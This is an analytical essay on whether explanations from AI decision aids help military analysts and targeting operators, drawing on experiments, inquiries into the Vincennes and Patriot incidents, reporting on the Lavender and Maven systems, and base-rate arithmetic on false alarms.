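Analysts outside intelligence also seem to care more about the data than about a model's reasons. *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (2025) reports that most of its participants, who use language models to analyse qualitative data such as interviews, judged a model by whether its results seemed meaningful and useful. Only those familiar with the models' limitations valued detailed rationales, and even they preferred to go straight to the data and consult a rationale when necessary. This preference is reasonable because a rationale is more text from the same model, whereas the data are independent of it. Judging a model by how useful its results seem is riskier, since an invented fact can seem useful.

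The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, consulted stakeholders for its 2022 report *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the institute found that technical work on explainability tends to concentrate on mathematics, and recommended fitting explanations to the recipient's expertise. It also warned that how analysts handle a system's output depends heavily on their working context, so developers need to understand analysts' work before designing explanations.

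An analyst's report then goes to someone else, who may need a different explanation. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) examined this problem for the Turing Institute in *AI and Strategic Decision Making*, with contributions from many people across the British government. A minister or commander cannot click through to the source documents during a meeting, so the analyst has to know and convey how reliable the software's contribution is. Similarly, the analysts in *Efficiency with Rigor!* often accepted a result because it looked good, but the people who received their findings needed a justification they could verify. The tool may therefore need to keep the evidence even if the analyst never opens it.

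Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) argue that transparency is especially important in intelligence analysis because experts there must make sense of partial and unreliable data. They contrast this view with that of earlier researchers, who worried that transparency could harm insight by adding to people's mental load. Both could be true of the same display at different moments. The targeteers and the language-model users wanted explanations mainly when something looked wrong or mattered enough to check, which is a reason to keep the details one click away.

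Six interviews are enough to uncover common problems. If 30% of analysts would misunderstand a button, the chance that at least one of six will misunderstand it is 88%. For a problem that affects 10% of analysts, the chance is 47%. But six interviews give little information about how common a problem is. If three of six analysts use a feature, the share among all analysts could plausibly be from about 12% to 88%. An analyst who finds a feature helpful may also still reach the wrong conclusion with it. Researchers can detect this only if the task has known answers and the study has a comparison group.

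### A test with known answers

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave German soldiers studying intelligence 50 news articles and 30 minutes to answer questions about the 2017 poison-gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria. Only about a third of the articles were directly useful. Another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest did not mention it. Fourteen soldiers had a language-model tool that answered questions with references to its sources, summarised articles, and labelled the people, places, organisations and times in them. The other fifteen had the same screen with an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts, working without the AI functions or a time limit, had supplied the answers that counted as correct.

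The soldiers with the language-model tool scored 18.2 points on average, against 11.5 for the others (p = 0.007). They did better mainly on questions with short factual answers, and showed no reliable advantage on questions that called for an argument. They also came closer to the experts' estimates of how likely various claims were to be true, but were no more confident in their judgements. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the tool saves time, because the experts took nearly four hours over the same work. That comparison is unsound, since the researchers limited both groups of soldiers to 30 minutes.

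The experiment shows that the whole tool helped, which no interview could have shown, but it does not isolate the effect of the source references because the comparison group had no AI answers. Even with the references, the search function gave wrong answers to two trick questions whose correct answers were "none" and "nothing".

The soldiers rated the summaries most suitable for military analysis, at 4.2 out of 5, and the labels least suitable, at 3.1. These ratings cannot show which functions raised performance, because everyone in that group had all of them. Three soldiers planned to use the labels to find relevant articles but gave up when they saw mistakes, such as people labelled as places. Those mistakes were visible at a glance, but a reader would have to check the article to notice a wrong answer in a well-written sentence.

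## How far the simulated tasks resemble real operations

Most of the experiments leave out the stakes and conditions of real operations. A German soldier who gave a wrong answer about Khan Shaykhun lost a few points, whereas the same kind of mistake in an operation can kill people. The person who makes it may also be exhausted, busy with other work, or facing an opponent who is trying to mislead them. Some of these omissions matter less than one might expect. The experiments often set realistic time limits but seldom use a realistic mix of targets and errors.

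### What the inquiries found

Hutchins and colleagues name two incidents as the impetus for the TADMUS program. In May 1987, the captain of the frigate USS Stark judged that an approaching Iraqi jet was no threat and held fire. The jet's missiles killed 37 sailors (Hutchins and colleagues say 27, apparently by mistake). In July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an approaching airliner that its captain had judged to be a threat, killing 290 people.

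The two captains made opposite mistakes. A greater readiness to fire might have saved the Stark, but it would also make another mistake like the Vincennes's more likely. Only better sensitivity, which in signal-detection terms is the ability to tell threats from non-threats, would help in both cases. A display that only makes officers more willing to accept advice therefore solves neither problem.

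Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry into the second case, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship destroyed the airliner seven minutes after detecting it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and an Iranian patrol plane had turned towards his ship.

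The Vincennes' computer had the right data on the airliner, which was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. A line showing the aircraft's past altitude, like the one in the later TADMUS display, addresses this error. But the investigators thought that stress, fixation on one task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, and these are hard to induce in volunteers. The mistake also passed from person to person, which an experiment with one person at one screen cannot reproduce. The Navy faulted an officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

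*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that US Patriot air-defence batteries apparently shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A third battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed the battery's radar. *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (The Times, 2004) reports that the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide whether it was a returning bomber or an incoming missile.

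The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the batteries ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators "to trust the system's software", as MIT Technology Review reported. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking those aircraft. The board wanted operators to have a larger role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews.

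An explanation of Patriot's reasoning might not have helped much. Operators who had learned to trust the software had little reason to study one, and the information they most needed was on another aircraft. A link to the radar planes would probably have helped more, judging by the air-defence and cockpit experiments.

### The experiments side by side

The table lists the conditions in the main experiments. In one of them, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested military personnel who had been awake for 24 hours.

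| Study | Participants | Time per decision | Advice that was right | Other duties or teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolcott and colleagues | 8 targeteers | No decision to make; they explained a plan | Not scored | None |
| Morrison and colleagues | 8 naval teams | Set by the approaching contacts | Not controlled | Teammates, many contacts |
| Setter and colleagues (2008) | 25 radar-image analysts | No limit; about 4 s per vehicle | 80% | None |
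| Hood (imagery) | 47 imagery analysts | No limit | Right only on average | None |
| Vogl and colleagues | 24 Army aviators | Continuous task | No wrong advice | Four tasks at once |
| Chan | 27 laboratory staff | No limit | 70% | None |
| Wright and colleagues | 60 students and residents | No limit; the mission paused | 67% | Camera feeds, messages |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 131 students | 25 s | 75% | None |
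| Gardony and colleagues (2024) | 36 soldiers | About 3 s used | Better as the target approached | None |
| Keller and colleagues | 186 people, 8 with military service | 17 to 27 s | A rule instead of advice | None |
| Alufaisan and colleagues | 300 people online | No limit | 69% or 84% | None |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 316 people online | 60 s clock, not enforced | 60% | None |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | 7 or 10 s for a first answer | About 50% | None |
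| Nitzl and colleagues | 29 soldiers | 30 min for the whole task | Not controlled | None |
| Smith and colleagues | 36 trained personnel | Up to 3 h per search | Secret | None |

The students and online volunteers lack an officer's experience, which may affect how they think as well as how well they perform. Hutchins and colleagues note that experts under pressure rarely compare options factor by factor, but the Recommender's charts are suited to that kind of comparison. Such charts may therefore suit novices better than the people who would use them in war.

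The volunteers may be better prepared than real operators in one respect, because they practised with the same aid that they used in the test. Tomsett and colleagues expect analysts in a military coalition to work with unfamiliar software, some of it belonging to allies, over networks so unreliable that the available services keep changing. Hardly any of the experiments tested people who knew the job but not the tool, though explanations ought to be most useful to them.

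Nearly all the participants in the studies in the table also worked alone. Targeting usually involves a chain of people, and an explanation shown to the first person may not get to the last. On the Vincennes, the captain depended on what others told him about the aircraft.

### How long people review a target

Published figures for recent wars are few and disputed. The best known come from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They described an AI program that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One source reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. According to the investigation, officers knew that the program erred in about 10% of cases.

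The Israeli military (IDF) disputes this account. It said in 2024 that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In October 2026, it responded to similar claims made in *NAZA*, a film that Abraham co-directed. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports the IDF's statement that only authorised intelligence officers identify targets and that commanders decide whether to strike. The IDF added that the film's interviewees usually knew only the early stages of the process.

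Neither reply gives a review time. Some officers may have spent 20 seconds per target even if the rules are as the IDF describes them, but that figure comes from one anonymous person's account of their own practice. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check such claims without access to the IDF's systems. The IDF acknowledged to The Jerusalem Post, for *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, that more mistakes can happen in operations such as a chaotic hostage rescue in June 2024, because people have less time to understand the situation.

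In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. They used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. The head of US Central Command said AI had shortened processes from hours or days to seconds.

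A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer for each target. If 50 teams had shared the work equally, each could have spent 72 minutes per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports the number of users, though most of them presumably don't approve strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes a former US official who called the time for review "exceedingly small" but gave no figure. Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

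Laboratory time limits are not clearly too short or too long. Students took about 11 seconds to check the Recommender, less than the disputed 20 seconds and far less than the captain of the Vincennes had. But the students had everything they needed on one screen, while someone who has to open the underlying intelligence on a person could spend 20 seconds just finding it.

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that media reports have cited US officials confirming American involvement, and have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so AI's role is still uncertain. If outdated intelligence was the cause, an explanation drawn from the same records would have repeated the error. A reviewer might have noticed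 the error from the date of the records, but only if they knew how to interpret an old date. RoboLeader's supervisors had that kind of information and apparently did not know how to interpret it.

### Why rarity matters

Suppose that a search area contains 10,000 objects and that 1 in 100 is a target. An aid catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It flags 90 of the 100 targets and 495 of the 9,900 other objects, so only 90 of its 585 flags are right, or about 15%. In general,

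share of flags that are right = hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of objects that are targets, h is the share of targets that the aid catches, and f is the share of other objects that it flags. With h and f fixed at 90% and 5%, rarity alone produces these differences:

| Share of objects that are targets | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

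An aid that seems excellent in a test where half the objects are targets can therefore be wrong about most of the objects it flags in the field, where targets are rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. For 80% of its flags to be right when 1 object in 100 is a target, it could flag only about 1 in 440 of the other objects, instead of 1 in 20. Patriot crews faced this problem in 2003. The Defense Science Board pointed to the difficulty of tracking a single missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

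Rarity also changes how explanations affect accuracy. In the invented example that introduced the measures, explanations raised accuracy by one percentage point with an aid that was right 80% of the time. If only 15% of the flags were right, the same changes in behaviour would reduce accuracy on the flagged objects by about 12 points.

Real analysts would soon stop accepting so many wrong flags, but then they might dismiss the correct ones too. Smith and colleagues call this the "cry wolf" effect and cite an experiment in which people complied less with alerts from a system that often gave false alarms. When most flags are wrong, an explanation has to help people recognise the few that are correct. The 2007 radar-image trial came closest to testing this, since most of the marks in its least reliable condition were wrong.

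The aid's misses also become harder to find. In the example, 10 of the 9,415 unflagged objects are targets, or about one in 940, and few people would keep looking at that rate. But every picture in the 2008 radar-image trial held several targets, so it was worth looking beyond the aid's marks.

The calculation assumes that someone can establish what each object really was. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor says that he and his two friends, who died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander needed to know who was in it. Students with the Recommender learned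 the correct answer after every mission, whereas the people who ordered this strike may never have had an answer that everyone accepted.

### Errors that come together

Experimenters usually scatter an aid's mistakes among its correct answers. If an aid is wrong a quarter of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that any five consecutive answers are all wrong is about one in a thousand. In operations, mistakes often have a common cause. If an enemy repaints its vehicles, recognition software may mislabel every one of them. Patriot's failures in 2003 all occurred within a few weeks, and the board listed well-known but uncorrected problems with friend-or-foe identification among the causes.

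An overall reliability figure is little help during a run of errors, because an aid that was right 80% of the time last month may be wrong in every case today. Military data are especially likely to shift in this way. Tomsett and colleagues note that the situation and the enemy's behaviour keep changing during an operation, and that there will not be enough time to clean and label new data for retraining.

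The enemy may also feed the software false data. None of the experiments in the table included an opponent who tried to mislead the aid. The British fighter pilots faced opponents who reacted, but their display gave no advice that an opponent could corrupt. An explanation can help a deceiver who knows how it works. If a panel lists flight inside an air lane as evidence that an aircraft is harmless, an attacker can fly in the lane. The TADMUS panel partly guarded against this because an officer could also check the case for treating the aircraft as a threat.

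### Scripted explanations

When experimenters write an aid's advice, they usually write its explanation too, and the two match. With RoboLeader and the Recommender, a careful reader could trace a mistake because the explanation accurately showed how the simulated aid had gone wrong.

An explanation from a working model may not show how the model reached its answer. A neural network doesn't list its reasons when it labels an image, so developers often use a second program to generate an explanation afterwards, such as a heat map meant to show which pixels affected the label. Tomsett and colleagues report that many of these methods are hard to validate and that some fail basic checks. One check replaces what the network has learned with random numbers. If the heat map barely changes, it cannot have shown what the network learned. A heat map that highlights a tank's turret may therefore reassure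 an analyst without good reason.

Experiments with scripted aids show what people can do with a truthful explanation. Real explanations may help less, and a misleading one could do harm that these experiments would not detect. Alufaisan and colleagues used working models and found no reliable benefit from explanations. This fits the concern that real explanations help less but doesn't confirm it, since the explanations in their study described the models accurately and may have failed for other reasons.

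### Stand-in tasks and stated preferences

A participant's task can also be artificial. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a common stand-in task, predicting what an AI will decide, with making the decision oneself. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals, and the decision was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The simulated AI was wrong on six meals, always at the same points in the sequence. It explained its decisions either by showing four meals it classed as similar or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

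In the stand-in task, 183 people knew the true fat content and guessed the AI's answer. Most preferred explanations that used example meals to those that used ingredient lists (62%) and trusted them more (58%). In the real task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with explanations. Most of these 65 preferred the ingredient lists (63%) and trusted them more (65%). But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with example meals and only 48% with ingredient lists (p = 0.01). A designer who relied on the stand-in task would have picked the better display, but because of a preference that did not carry over to the real task, where most people preferred the worse one.

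Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suggest that predicting an AI's answer forces people to study its explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore it. Their evidence that explanations helped overall is weaker. People scored 74% with explanations and 68% with the advice alone (p = 0.02), but the second group had only 19 people, and the test treated each of their answers as coming from a different person.

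The Air Force targeteers did a stand-in task, working out why an expert system had ranked its targets as it did, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they would have caught a bad plan. Thinking aloud may distort behaviour in a similar way. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to talk through the real food task, eight preferred the example meals, as people had in the stand-in task. The six intelligence analysts who tried a language-model tool also thought aloud, and they may have checked its answers more carefully than they would at work.

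### A day and a night awake

Smith and colleagues studied fatigue in active-duty personnel formally trained to find threats on the sea floor. The participants searched sonar images for up to three hours in each of four sessions, starting at 07:00, 18:00, 00:30 and 07:00 the next day. Each person did one of the two daytime sessions unaided, for comparison. In the other three sessions, an aid drew dashed circles around possible targets without explanation. Average alertness, measured with wristbands, fell from above 80 out of 100 during the day to 58 the next morning. Fatigue is considered a safety risk when the score is below 70.

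| Measure, with the aid | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong marks accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| How well confidence tracked accuracy (0.5 is chance) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Minutes taken | 103 | 84 | 73 |

Tired operators found as many targets as rested ones but trusted the aid less. Their confidence was also a slightly poorer guide to whether they were right, as measured by the chance that an operator felt surer of a correct detection than of a false alarm. This matters in practice because commanders use operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate.

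The experiment cannot show whether the aid protected people from fatigue, because nobody worked without the aid when tired. Rested operators found 79% of the targets with or without it. Practice may also have hidden some of the effects of fatigue. The participants had had more practice by the time they were tired, and in the later sessions they worked faster and had a lower false-alarm rate, changes that fatigue is unlikely to cause.

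Many of the radar-image analysts opened their window of reference pictures only when they felt unsure. If tired people are worse at judging when they are wrong, they may consult explanations at the wrong moments. Nobody has tested this, and the measured decline in that judgment was small.

### What simplification buys

Researchers cannot determine from real operations whether an explanation works. The Vincennes shot down an airliner under a combination of pressures that will never recur exactly, and no inquiry can rerun those seven minutes with a different display. In a simulation, an experimenter can give a hundred people the same mission, show the explanation to half of them, and attribute the difference in performance to it. Measuring overreliance also requires giving people wrong advice, which would be unsafe with a crew that has live missiles.

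Full realism would make some questions almost impossible to study. If 1 object in 100 is a target, a participant has to examine about 5,000 objects to see 50 targets, which takes about 14 hours at ten seconds each. Experimenters therefore make targets and errors common, even though people will behave differently as a result. They can at least compare several rates, as the radar-image trial of 2007 did.

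A disappointing result in an easy setting can also be informative. The students with the Recommender were rested, had no other duties and saw truthful charts, yet they accepted more than a quarter of its wrong recommendations. Fatigue, other duties and a less truthful explanation would probably not lower that rate, although experienced officers might notice errors that students miss. Success in an easy setting is weaker evidence about real operations, because any of the missing pressures could prevent it.

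Realism can also limit what researchers may publish. Smith and colleagues modelled their aid on systems already in service, so they had to keep its detection and false-alarm rates secret. The operators found about 79% of the targets, but outsiders cannot tell whether they would have found more by accepting every mark the aid made.
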